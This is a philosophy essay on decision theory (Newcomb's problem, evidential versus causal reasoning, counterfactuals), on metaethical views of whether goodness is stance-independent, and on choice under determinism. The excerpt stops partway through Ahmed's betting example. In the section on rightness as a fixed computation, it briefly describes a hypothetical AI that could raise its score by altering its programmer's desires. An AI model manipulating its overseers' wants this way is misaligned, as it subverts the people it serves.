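# Can goodness and choice be objective? What counterfactual and acausal reasoning imply

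## What does it mean to say that one choice is better than another?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is not sure what her choice will lead to. Metaethics studies what moral claims are about, and whether anything makes them true apart from what people think and want. Both are concerned with judgments that one choice would be better than another. Such a judgment compares what would follow from each of two options. The agent will take at most one of them, so at least half of the comparison is about something that never happens.

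Philosophers disagree about how to compare choices. Some ask what each option would cause. Others ask what each option would be evidence of, and some of them think it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act does not influence. The two methods usually rank options the same way. When they differ, it is unclear whether any fact settles which option is best, or whether options can only be ranked relative to what somebody believes.

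### A doctor and three drugs

Suppose a doctor has a patient in pain and can give only one of three drugs. Drug B will relieve most of the pain. One of drugs A and C will relieve all of it and the other will do nothing, but the test to find out which is which takes a week. If full relief scores 10, partial relief 9 and no relief 0, then A and C are each worth 5 on average, since they look equally likely to work, and B is worth 9 for certain. She should give B. In fact, C is the drug that works completely, but she has no way of knowing that.

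The doctor is right to give drug B, even though she knows it is not the best drug, because she does not know which of the others is. There is also a sense in which she should have given C, the best drug. The objective ought is what one should do given all the facts, and the subjective ought is what one should do given one's own beliefs and evidence. Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) opens with the same division, between acts that are objectively right and acts that are subjectively right. Spencer's *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019) uses a case with the same numbers, in which an agent picks one of three boxes holding $0, $9 and $10. It describes her as objectively required to take the $10 box and rationally required to take the $9 box.

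Someone who asks whether her choice was "objectively" better than the alternatives could have any of three things in mind.

The first is the goodness of the outcome. This is stance-independent if it would be good for the patient's pain to stop, whatever anyone believes, wants or approves of. The second is the value of the option. This is objective if there is a fact about whether giving C would have worked out best, whatever the doctor believed about C. An option's objective value determines whether it is in fact the best one. The third is the verdict that giving B was rational. Here the question is whether there is a correct answer to what a person with the doctor's evidence and aims should do, or whether different people simply apply different standards.

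Whether goodness is objective and whether there are facts about what an untaken choice would have led to are separate questions. A philosopher who thinks that things are good only relative to somebody's wants can still hold that a particular drug would have given the patient what he wanted. Someone else might be sure that suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, yet doubt that there is any fact about what an untried drug would have done. Decision theory mostly doesn't address whether goodness is objective. In the formulas below, V stands for the value of an outcome, which Spencer and Wells define in *Why Take Both Boxes?* as the degree to which the agent finds the outcome desirable for its own sake. A moral philosopher could instead use V for goodness that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and the arithmetic would be the same.

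### Newcomb's problem

Evidential and causal decision theorists agree about the doctor's case but disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969.

An agent has two boxes in front of her. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. She knows all of this, and that nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

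| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent took it. Write A □→ O for the counterfactual "if the agent did A, outcome O would result". A counterfactual is a statement of what would be the case if something, possibly contrary to fact, were so. Then:

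AV(A) = Σ T(A □→ O) × V(O)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and T is 1 when the counterfactual is true and 0 when it is false. If exactly one outcome would result from A, the sum equals that outcome's value. In the doctor's case, the actual values of A, B and C are 0, 9 and 10.

An example in Spencer and Wells shows why the counterfactual in the formula matters. An extortionist in a car park credibly threatens to smash a moviegoer's windscreen unless she pays him $10. She refuses, and returns to a broken windscreen that will cost $1,000 to replace. Paying had the higher actual value, because the windscreen would have been whole if she had paid. Not paying is $10 cheaper only if we hold the broken windscreen fixed. The actual value of an option not taken depends on how the world would have been if it had been taken, which may differ from how the world is. This complication doesn't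 arise in Newcomb's problem, because the opaque box would have the same contents whichever option the chooser took. We can therefore read the actual values from a single column of the table, and in both columns taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more.

The agent cannot see which column she is in, so she needs some kind of average. The evidential expected value of an option, also known as its news value, weights each outcome by its probability on the evidence that she takes the option:

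EEV(A) = Σ C(O | A) × V(O)

C is her credence, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(O | A) is her credence in O given A. Let a dollar be worth one unit, and let her be 99% confident that the predictor is right, whichever option she takes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works the figures through:

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EEV(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

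According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should maximise this quantity and so should take one box. Taking one box maximises it whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so he need only be slightly better than chance.

The causal expected value of an option weights each outcome by how likely it is that the option would bring it about:

CEV(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × V(O)

This is the formula for actual value with credence in place of truth. Stalnaker suggested the idea in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Since her choice has no effect on the contents, she uses the same q for both options:

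CEV(one box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = q × 1,000,000

CEV(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should maximise causal expected value. On this view, she should take both boxes, because doing so has a causal expected value 1,000 higher than taking only one, whatever q is.

| Credence that the million is there | CEV of one box | CEV of two boxes |
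|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Both evidential figures appear in this table, in different rows. The 990,000 is the value of taking one box to somebody who is nearly sure the million is there, and the 11,000 is the value of taking two boxes to somebody who is nearly sure it isn't. An evidential decision theorist thinks we should compare values across rows, because learning which option she takes would move the agent from one row to the other. A causal decision theorist thinks we should compare only within a row, because the choice doesn't affect whether the million is in the box.

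Neither side has persuaded the other in more than fifty years, and both positions are appealing. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up richer. Two-boxers reply with an analogy from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that buying a business-class ticket is a way to get rich. On the two-boxers' account, a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 should be congratulated on the offer she received but not on her choice, because she could have taken $1,001,000.

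The same structure can arise without a science-fiction predictor. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, which would make smoking a sign of cancer risk but not a cause of it. For a smoker who believes this, the textbook gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and sets her credence in cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. The evidential expected value of smoking is then −7, against −2 for not smoking, even though she is certain that smoking is harmless and that she enjoys it. Not smoking would only spare her evidence that she is likely to get cancer. Defenders of EDT reply that in real cases the gene would act through a craving, and the smoker can already feel whether she has one. Once she takes the craving into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes, and the two theories agree again. This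 "tickle defence" is a reasonable answer for smoking, but it is weaker for Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the act remains good evidence of what is in the box.

### Two ways of supposing that an act is done

Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, gives a definition of expected value that is neutral between EDT and CDT. To find the expected value of an act A, we suppose that the agent does A, revise her probabilities to fit, and work out how good things are on average. The two theories disagree about what "suppose" means here.

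Ordinary language marks the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a well-known pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that an assassin killed Kennedy will accept the indicative sentence, the one with "didn't" and "did". The counterfactual sentence is a much bolder claim, because it suggests that a second gunman was standing by. To judge the indicative, a person adds "Oswald didn't do it" to what she already believes, including that Kennedy was killed, and infers that someone else killed him. To judge the counterfactual, she imagines the situation just before the shooting, removes Oswald's shot, and works out what would have happened next. The encyclopedia describes a world where the indicative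 is true and the counterfactual false, because a lone fanatic other than Oswald killed Kennedy, with no accomplice or backup. Lewis credited the observation to Ernest Adams, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out that Adams's own sentences were about whether Kennedy would be alive today. Adams argued that one of them is justified and the other is not, and was careful not to infer that one is true and the other false. That caution matters to anyone who suspects that counterfactuals are useful without being statements of fact.

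Collins uses a picture from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen to show how the two kinds of supposing affect probabilities. Each way the world might be is a point on a table, and mud covers the table, more thickly where the agent thinks the truth is more likely to lie. Supposing A as news means wiping away all the mud outside the region where A is true, which is called conditionalising. Supposing A counterfactually means moving each bit of mud outside that region to the nearest point inside it, without removing any. Collins calls this imaging.

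The picture gives the right answers for Newcomb's problem. Say the agent is undecided, with credence one half in each option, and trusts the predictor to 99%. Her mud then lies in four patches:

- one box, million there: 49.5%
- one box, opaque box empty: 0.5%
- two boxes, million there: 0.5%
- two boxes, opaque box empty: 49.5%

Suppose she takes one box. If she wipes away the two-box patches, 99% of the remaining mud lies where the million is. If she slides the mud instead, the mud from "two boxes, million there" moves to "one box, million there", because the nearest world in which she takes one box has the same contents. The mud from the empty two-box patch likewise moves to the empty one-box patch, so 50% of the mud is still on the million. Wiping gives the evidential expected value of one-boxing and sliding gives the causal one, and the dispute between them depends entirely on what counts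 as the "nearest" world.

Stalnaker and Lewis built their theories of counterfactuals on that word. On their similarity account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Lewis first relied on our everyday sense of overall similarity, but Kit Fine showed in 1975 that this gives wrong answers. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world where he presses it and the wiring fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins. In 1979 Lewis therefore ranked the kinds of similarity that matter. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance counts for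 little or nothing. The nearest world where Nixon presses the button therefore shares our whole past until about that moment, departs from it through a tiny "miracle", and then follows our laws, so the missiles launch. In Newcomb's problem, this means that yesterday's prediction stays fixed whichever option one supposes, which is why counterfactual supposing favours two boxes. Critics have complained that Lewis fitted the ranking to the verdicts he already wanted, and he openly worked backwards from counterfactuals that seem true.

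### Acting for the sake of what one does not cause

Police are questioning two prisoners in separate cells. If both confess, each serves 5 years; if both stay silent, each serves 1; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 8. Whatever the other does, each serves less time by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers a version in which the prisoners are psychological twins who think alike and know it. Neither can influence the other, but each can reason, "If I stay silent, my twin is very likely staying silent too."

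*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the chance that the twins make the same choice at 80%. A prisoner who stays silent should expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and one who confesses should expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. A prisoner who stays silent for this reason is reasoning acausally, because she chooses for the sake of her twin's silence, which her choice does not cause but is reliably connected with. She need not believe in telepathy or backward causation. Someone who takes only the opaque box in order to be a person for whom the predictor left a million is reasoning in the same way.

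This kind of case may be more common than the examples suggest. The textbook also describes a voter who is almost certain that one vote won't decide the election, and who thinks that 1 or 2% of her candidate's supporters will reach the same decision as she does, for the same reasons. The expected effect of her single vote doesn't justify the trouble of casting it, but the vote may be worth much more as evidence of what thousands of people like her are doing. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, asks whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a high correlation with something desirable is motive enough. According to the encyclopedia, a good decision aims at "the good and not just signs of the good", and the twins should confess.

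If correlation between an act and an outcome is enough reason to act, it is harder to say which facts make one option better than another. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher evidential expected value, by 979,000, while the opaque box is shut. Once the agent looks inside, taking two boxes has the higher value, by 1,000, whatever she sees, even though the money has not moved. Evidential expected value depends on what the agent knows, so anyone who wants options to have an objective value must look for it elsewhere. The leading candidate is actual value, which some philosophers argue EDT cannot accommodate. But actual value requires a fact about what the option not taken would have led to. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) starts from the standard statement of objective consequentialism, that the right action is the one with the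 best consequences, and doubts that the facts it requires exist.

The dispute also bears on goodness. Collins argues that whether we can coherently treat a desire as a belief about what is objectively good depends on how we calculate expected value when we suppose that an act is performed. We can if we move the probability of each ruled-out possibility to the most similar remaining ones (sliding the mud), but not if we remove that probability and rescale the rest (wiping). Two people can also agree on every probability and payoff in Newcomb's problem, and on what the agent wants, and still disagree about which choice is rational. If one of them is mistaken, the mistake is not about the boxes, the predictor or the agent's desires, and it is far from obvious what else it could be about.

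## Would good things still be good if we valued different things?

Most people think cruelty would not become good if everyone came to approve of it. Philosophers use this case to test whether goodness is stance-independent, meaning independent of our attitudes. If our attitudes made things good, changing them should change what is good. So if cruelty would stay bad however we felt about it, its badness seems to come from something other than our attitudes.

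Children apply a version of the test. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Does Your Morality Care What You Think?* (2008), a dialogue in the AI researcher's series of blog posts on metaethics, begins with a study of schoolchildren. The children say that standing on the desks is all right if the teacher allows it, but that taking things from another child's backpack is not all right even if the teacher allows it.

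In the dialogue, Subhan, who thinks people created moral facts, asks Obert, who thinks they are fixed, why a new taste for anchovy pizza would make it right to eat anchovy pizza when a new taste for killing would not make it right to kill. Obert answers that eating pizza is right because the eater enjoys it, so a change of taste changes the consequences. He says killing is wrong because it ends the victim's inner life, which the killer's tastes don't affect. The test therefore has to change only what people approve of and leave the consequences, including any suffering, as they are. If the victims of cruelty came to enjoy it too, even somebody who thinks badness is entirely independent of us could say that cruelty had become harmless.

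### Goodness as what we approve of

According to simple subjectivism, "cruelty is good" means "I approve of cruelty" or "my society approves of cruelty". The theory fails the test because it implies that cruelty would be good if we approved of it. It also makes moral progress hard to describe. Yudkowsky gives the example of slavery in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). We want to say that our ancestors were mistaken to think they should enslave defeated enemies, but on this theory they were right for as long as they approved of it. Subjectivists explain why people answer "no" to the question about cruelty by saying that we judge the imagined world by our current attitudes, which condemn it.

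A more careful theory, in Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, Lewis proposes, is to want to want it, so a smoker who wants a cigarette but doesn't want to have that desire does not value the cigarette. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. People can therefore value things that are not values. Slave owners might have stopped valuing slavery if they had vividly imagined a slave's life, in which case it was never a value.

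The test is still a problem for Lewis's definition, because our dispositions could have been different too. His example is that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. On his definition, it seems they would then have been values.

One way to avoid this result is to tie goodness to the dispositions we actually have. Let D(w) be the set of things we would value under ideal conditions if w is the way the world is, and let @ be the actual world. There are then two versions of the theory:

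- Untied: X is good in w if and only if X is in D(w).
- Tied: X is good in w if and only if X is in D(@).

On the tied version, a world full of people who love cruelty is bad, even though its inhabitants would deny it, because we judge it by what people in our world are disposed to value.

### Two ways of supposing that we value cruelty

The pair of sentences about Oswald and Kennedy has a counterpart here:

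- If it turns out that we value cruelty, then cruelty is good.
- If we had valued cruelty, cruelty would have been good.

On the tied version, the first sentence is true and the second is false. Water is a familiar comparison. If it turns out that the liquid in our lakes isn't H₂O, then water isn't H₂O. But if our lakes had held some other liquid, that liquid would not have been water. Supposing that something turns out to be so changes which world we take to be @, while supposing it counterfactually changes w and keeps @ fixed.

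The two ways of supposing give different probabilities. Someone who accepts the tied version might be 90% sure that people would not value cruelty under ideal conditions. In van Fraassen's picture of mud on a table, 10% of her mud then lies on worlds where they would. If she supposes by wiping away the other 90%, cruelty is good in every remaining world, so the probability that it is good is 1. If she supposes by sliding the mud to the nearest worlds where people value cruelty, each bit of mud keeps the standard of the world it came from, so the probability is 0.1. Expected values that use goodness instead of desire would differ as a result.

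Robust moral realists believe that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's dispositions, actual or possible, so they can reject both sentences. But even a realist might change her mind on *learning* that people value cruelty under ideal conditions. Suppose she is 1% confident that cruelty is good, and thinks people under ideal conditions judge such questions correctly nine times in ten. If she learns that they value cruelty, her confidence should rise to about 8%. She treats our approval as evidence that something is good, but not as what makes it good, much as a two-boxer treats taking one box as evidence that the million is there, but not as what puts it there. A change of verdict on the "turns out" reading therefore doesn't show that goodness depends on us.

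| Theory | If it turns out that we value cruelty | If we had valued cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | good | good |
| Dispositional theory, untied | good | good |
| Dispositional theory, tied | good | bad |
| Robust realism | bad, though the discovery may be evidence that it is good | bad |

This makes the counterfactual reading look like the better test of stance-independence, but a dispositional theory can pass it just by adding the word "actual" to its definition of value. Lewis himself distrusted this move. He pointed out that if we had been disposed to value petty sleaze, we might have followed the same rule we follow now, using "value" for whatever we are actually disposed to value. We would then have spoken truly in calling petty sleaze a value. He thought that adding "actual" makes the worry harder to state but does not remove it. He conceded that, strictly speaking,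 J. L. Mackie might be right that there are no genuine values, but held that, loosely speaking, the things we are disposed to value deserve the name well enough.

Realists don't need the manoeuvre, and they think it provides too little. *Morality is Objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if no reasons are stance-independent, a person can never have a reason to care about anything other than what she already cares about, which its author finds crazy. A dispositional theorist can answer part of this, because what someone would value on full acquaintance may be very different from what she cares about today. But his only objection to a person who would remain cruel on full acquaintance is that "we" are not like that.

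Realists have to explain how anyone could learn about a goodness that doesn't depend on human standards. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a mind with no knowledge of morality would have no reason to think one procedure more likely than another to discover it. *The Meaning of Right* makes the same point against a sceptic who claims to know nothing about what is right. Such a sceptic couldn't even reject the rule "do whatever Emperor Ming says" without relying on some moral knowledge. This is a good argument against total scepticism, but it is weaker against realists. They deny only that our moral intuitions create the moral facts, and most of them think the intuitions are a partial guide to those facts.

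### Rightness as a fixed computation

Yudkowsky proposes that "right" names a particular, very complicated computation that everyone uses constantly but nobody can write down. Given a situation, it checks whether the child survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice has been done, and many other things. It also includes the moral arguments that would move us if we heard them.

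Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of function. We can treat "sexy" as a function of both an admirer and the person admired, so that its output changes with the admirer. Or we can fix one admirer's taste and treat the word as a function of the person admired alone. Yudkowsky reads "right" in the second way. Suppose somebody slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If rightness took the agent's current values as an input, killing would become right. On his reading, the only input is the situation, and people still die, so killing stays wrong. He might well kill, but something other than morality would be guiding him.

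*Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) makes the same point with two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", one computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" and the other computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2 + 3?" Any output from the second calculator would be correct, so it is useless. Yudkowsky thinks a person who asks what is right resembles the first calculator, and that subjectivists describe her as if she were the second. He came to the idea by imagining an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. Suppose it scores 20 for making 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 for making 30 units of something he wants strongly. It can do better by altering the programmer so that he strongly wants something easy to make, such as iron atoms. We don't think that future would be good, so we don't think goodness is just satisfying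 whatever desires exist.

One objection is that our sense that killing would still be wrong if we valued different things might be an illusion. In *Math is Subjunctively Objective* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a burst of neutrinos that makes him believe 2 + 3 = 6, and says that 2 + 3 would still be 5. An imagined critic replies that he only thinks so because he is imagining the case with his present, undamaged brain. After the neutrinos, he would insist just as firmly that 2 + 3 = 6 whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that it matters. Every judgment about an imagined case comes from the brain one has now, but it doesn't follow that the judgment is about that brain. He compares this to a psychiatrist who would call a defendant insane if the defence were paying him, but whose opinion is still good evidence when the judge pays him and he examines the man honestly.

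I think the reply successfully defends the view's consistency, and Yudkowsky is right that a belief can have a cause in the brain without being about the brain.

It gives less support to the idea that morality is like arithmetic. Counting sheep, counting rocks and using a pocket calculator all give 2 + 3 = 5, and somebody who believes otherwise will wrongly predict how many sheep come home. But somebody with strange views about murder need not make any wrong predictions. Subhan raises this in the dialogue when he says there is no evidence that morality was at work in the universe before humans arrived.

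The view is also closer to the tied dispositional theory than it first appears. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the posts, asked whether "I should do X" just means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky said it instead means that X answers a question such as "What will save my people, and how can we all have more fun?", which doesn't mention the speaker's wants. Ord then described Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes her openness to those arguments, and that her "should" refers to where they would lead her. So what is right by Mary's standard depends on how she is disposed to respond to arguments, as it does in Lewis's theory.

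So on the "turns out" reading, the computation might approve of something we now find appalling, since nobody can inspect it. It seems to follow that the appalling thing was right all along. Yudkowsky would not describe this as a fact about how a word gets its reference. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he imagines three people who find a pie, one of whom wants all of it. He says that fairness is a third each, and that he cares about that logical standard whatever anyone calls it. This is convincing for a pie, where we can state the standard. When we can't, something has to settle which of many possible standards we have in mind, and he offers only what is already in our heads.

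Ord also asked what happens if Mary's present values approve of a change to new values, and the new values approve of a further change that her present values would reject. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing changes that count as progress, such as those from learning a fact, from changes that count as damage, such as those from a drug. He added that telling them apart is a moral judgment, and that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead a person to different values. If so, Mary's present state may not determine a single computation.

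### Moral Twin Earth

The main objection to views of this kind comes from a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised in the early 1990s, adapting an older one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O, and the inhabitants call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water is XYZ", both are right, and they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

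On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other, but a different standard governs their use of these words. Suppose our moral judgments ultimately follow the consequences of actions, while theirs follow duties that hold whatever the consequences. When we say it is right to break a promise to prevent a greater harm, and they say it is wrong, we seem to disagree. If "right" worked like "water", we would mean different things by it and would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons used the case against realists who thought that moral words refer to whatever natural property regulates their use. Holland (2001), in *Dispositional Theories of Value Meet Moral Twin Earth*, applied it to theories like Lewis's.

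The same point applies to the value-changing pill. We say that breaking the promise would still be right if the pill made us disapprove of it, while people on the other planet say that it would still be wrong if the pill made them approve. Each answer is correct by the speaker's own standard. Even a being that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips could say that paperclips would still be what matters if someone altered it to want staples. "Good" would then vary with the speaker, much as "here" does. Hájek and Philip Pettit use this idea for a different purpose in the debate over desire and belief. Passing the test shows that a speaker holds her standard fixed when she imagines having other attitudes, which anyone can do with any standard.

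*Intuition and Observation*, a paper on the philosophy of mathematics, distinguishes realism, the idea that there is an independent reality, from objectivity, the idea that only one side of a disagreement can be right. It argues that realism holds for mathematics but objectivity does not fully hold. Yudkowsky's rightness is in a similar position. What each computation outputs is a fact that nobody's opinion alters, but two communities with different computations would both be speaking truly.

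Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He says in *The Meaning of Right* that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. On his account, the paperclip maximiser isn't mistaken about what is right, because it doesn't consider that question. It only computes which actions lead to more paperclips. If we ask whether saving lives is *really* better than making paperclips, he answers that it is, since "better" already refers to our standard.

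This is fairly plausible for paperclips, but harder to accept about the people of Moral Twin Earth, who argue, feel guilt and give reasons we can follow. A commenter on the essay *Alienation and Meta-Ethics* notes that even the paperclip maximiser seems less alien if we suppose it has a moral theory, because we could then ask it whether it would want to be in pain.

Yudkowsky expects the problem to be smaller among humans. People share most of their psychology, so two people who disagree about what is right may both be approximating an answer they would reach with enough facts and time. *By Which It May Be Judged* allows that some disputes about fairness come from errors of reasoning or fact, and others from people wanting different things. How many are of the second kind is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky gives reasons to hope the number is small but little evidence that it is.

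David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) argue that people who mean different things by a word can still really disagree, because they can dispute how the word should be used. Two sports fans may know all the same facts about a racehorse and still argue over whether it is an athlete, because they disagree about what the word should cover. We and our twins could likewise be arguing over which standard should guide action. The commenter on *Alienation and Meta-Ethics* similarly suggests that a moral claim partly states what the speaker's moral theory endorses and partly expresses support for that theory. Both accounts explain why people on the two planets would keep arguing, but neither supplies a fact that makes one side right, unless the question of which standard should guide action has a stance-independent answer.

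Robust realists say that the two planets disagree because their words refer to the same goodness, and that at least one planet is wrong about it. This is the most straightforward reading of the case, but realists have to explain how both communities came to refer to a property that doesn't govern the judgments of at least one of them. They also face the question of why the property would matter to those who don't already care about it. Yudkowsky remarks that if a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, we would still have to decide whether to follow it. A realist can reply that a true standard gives people reasons whether or not they respond to them. Anyone who wants the standard to appeal to agents with other values will need a further argument, such as Gary Drescher's attempt to derive ethics from acausal reasoning.

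## Is choice real if everything that will happen is already fixed?

When someone compares two options, she assumes she could choose either. This seems to conflict with determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time together fix everything that happens at every other time. If determinism is true, the state of the universe before the doctor was born already guaranteed that she would give drug B, and there is no possible world with our past and our laws in which she gives drug C. Nobody knows whether our universe is deterministic, but people have to choose anyway, and it would be strange if a theory of rational choice worked only if physics turned out a particular way.

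### Choice as a computation

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argues in his book *Good and Real* (2006), and more briefly in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), that determinism leaves choice intact. In the talk he imagines a computer program that simulates a small world with fairly intelligent agents. The program specifies how this world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so nothing in it could turn out differently. One agent has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It likes fruit and dislikes falling, so it moves right.

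According to Drescher, a choice is nothing more than a computation that selects an action based on how desirable things would be if the agent took it. He compares it to adding up a list of numbers. The total is fixed before anyone starts, but the adding still really happens. Likewise, the agent's move was fixed from the start, but the agent still compares what would happen if it moved left with what would happen if it moved right, and it moves right because of that comparison.

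A fatalist thinks there is no point in doing anything in particular, because the future is already fixed. Drescher agrees that the future can't be changed, but denies that this makes acting pointless. An agent that compares its options correctly gets what it wants more often than one that acts at random or gives up. Anyone designing agents to achieve goals would therefore make them compare their options, and natural selection would favour creatures that did.

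Whether this makes choice real depends on what we require of a real choice. Compatibilists think people can choose freely in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists think they can't. An incompatibilist can accept Drescher's whole account and add that the agent only ever had one option, because the program was compatible with only one move. On Drescher's account, it is an objective fact that the agent's computation considered two moves, but the simulated world never left the second one open. Considering both moves is enough to make deliberation worthwhile, though an incompatibilist who cares about praise and blame may think a real choice requires more.

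### Having a choice about the distant past

Drescher supposes that our universe is deterministic, and calls a complete state of it "hand-up" if the laws of physics imply that his right hand is raised a billion years after that state. On a whim, he would like the state of the universe a billion years ago to have been hand-up. He only has to raise his hand. If he lowers it, the ancient state was not hand-up.

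He isn't claiming to change the past, or to cause it, since causes come before their effects. His claim is that he has exactly as much choice about whether the ancient state was hand-up as he has about his hand. His reasoning has four steps:

1. In a deterministic world, he cannot change whether his hand will go up.
2. He still has a choice about it, because he selects the action by considering what would be the case if he took it.
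3. He cannot change the ancient state either, but it would be hand-up if he raised his hand and not if he lowered it.
4. So he has a choice about the ancient state too.

On this view, someone who kept his hand down because he couldn't change the past would be repeating the fatalist's mistake. Drescher calls the link in step 3 the "would be-if" or subjunctive relation, and thinks it can hold without causation. He uses it to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and, later, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

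A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. The agent's deliberation causes his hand to go up but doesn't cause the ancient state. She can say that this is the difference that matters, even though he can't change either. Granting that he can't change them doesn't make her a fatalist, because she thinks there is a point in acting whenever the act would bring about something good.

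She can also question step 3, because it conflates the two kinds of supposing in the sentences about Oswald and Kennedy. Determinism implies that if Drescher *raises* his hand, the ancient state *was* hand-up. It is a further claim that if he *had raised* his hand when in fact he didn't, the ancient state *would have been* different. On Lewis's theory this is false, because the nearest world where he raises his hand shares our distant past. Drescher supports the step by arguing that he can't reasonably raise his hand without expecting the past to correspond, but that only shows that raising it is evidence about the past.

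Drescher knows about this objection and says that existing theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, may not be the right ones for making choices. But he has no formal theory to replace them. He offers the example as a case that a good theory should get right, and describes his book as sketching something like a modified evidentialist theory. So a reader who already rejects EDT is unlikely to find the example decisive.

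Some of its appeal also comes from how Drescher describes the ancient state. "Hand-up" covers a vast number of particle arrangements, grouped by what they lead to. If someone listed the same arrangements particle by particle, without mentioning hands, few of us would feel we had any choice about whether the universe was once in one of them.

### A broken law or a different past

Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) that determinism causes trouble for causal decision theory. We have no causal control over the past or the laws of nature, so a causal decision theorist should hold both fixed. But together they determine what the agent does, which leaves no room to suppose that she does anything else. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, expresses the problem as two claims that both seem true: if you had chosen differently,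 no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. On standard theories of counterfactuals, determinism forces us to deny one of them.

Lewis denies the first, since on his theory a small miracle, perhaps in a single neuron, would have led you to choose differently. Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr deny the second. They think the laws would have held without exception, and the past would have been different all the way back. Dorr thinks this is less extravagant than it sounds, because the differences could be as small as the exact arrangement of some atoms. Daniel Nolan has defended a third option, which is to accept both claims and admit that we are then talking about an impossible world.

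Most decisions don't depend on which of these is right, because nobody cares where a few atoms were ten thousand years ago. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, invented bets that give people a reason to care.

### Betting on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past determined that she would now take Bet 2. Suzie is sure that determinism is true and that Billy is telling the truth.

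| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

In each column, Bet 1 is $9 better. Let p be Suzie's credence in P. Nothing she does now affects the distant past, so a causal decision theorist uses the same p for both bets:

CEV(Bet 1) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 11p − 1

CEV(Bet 2) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

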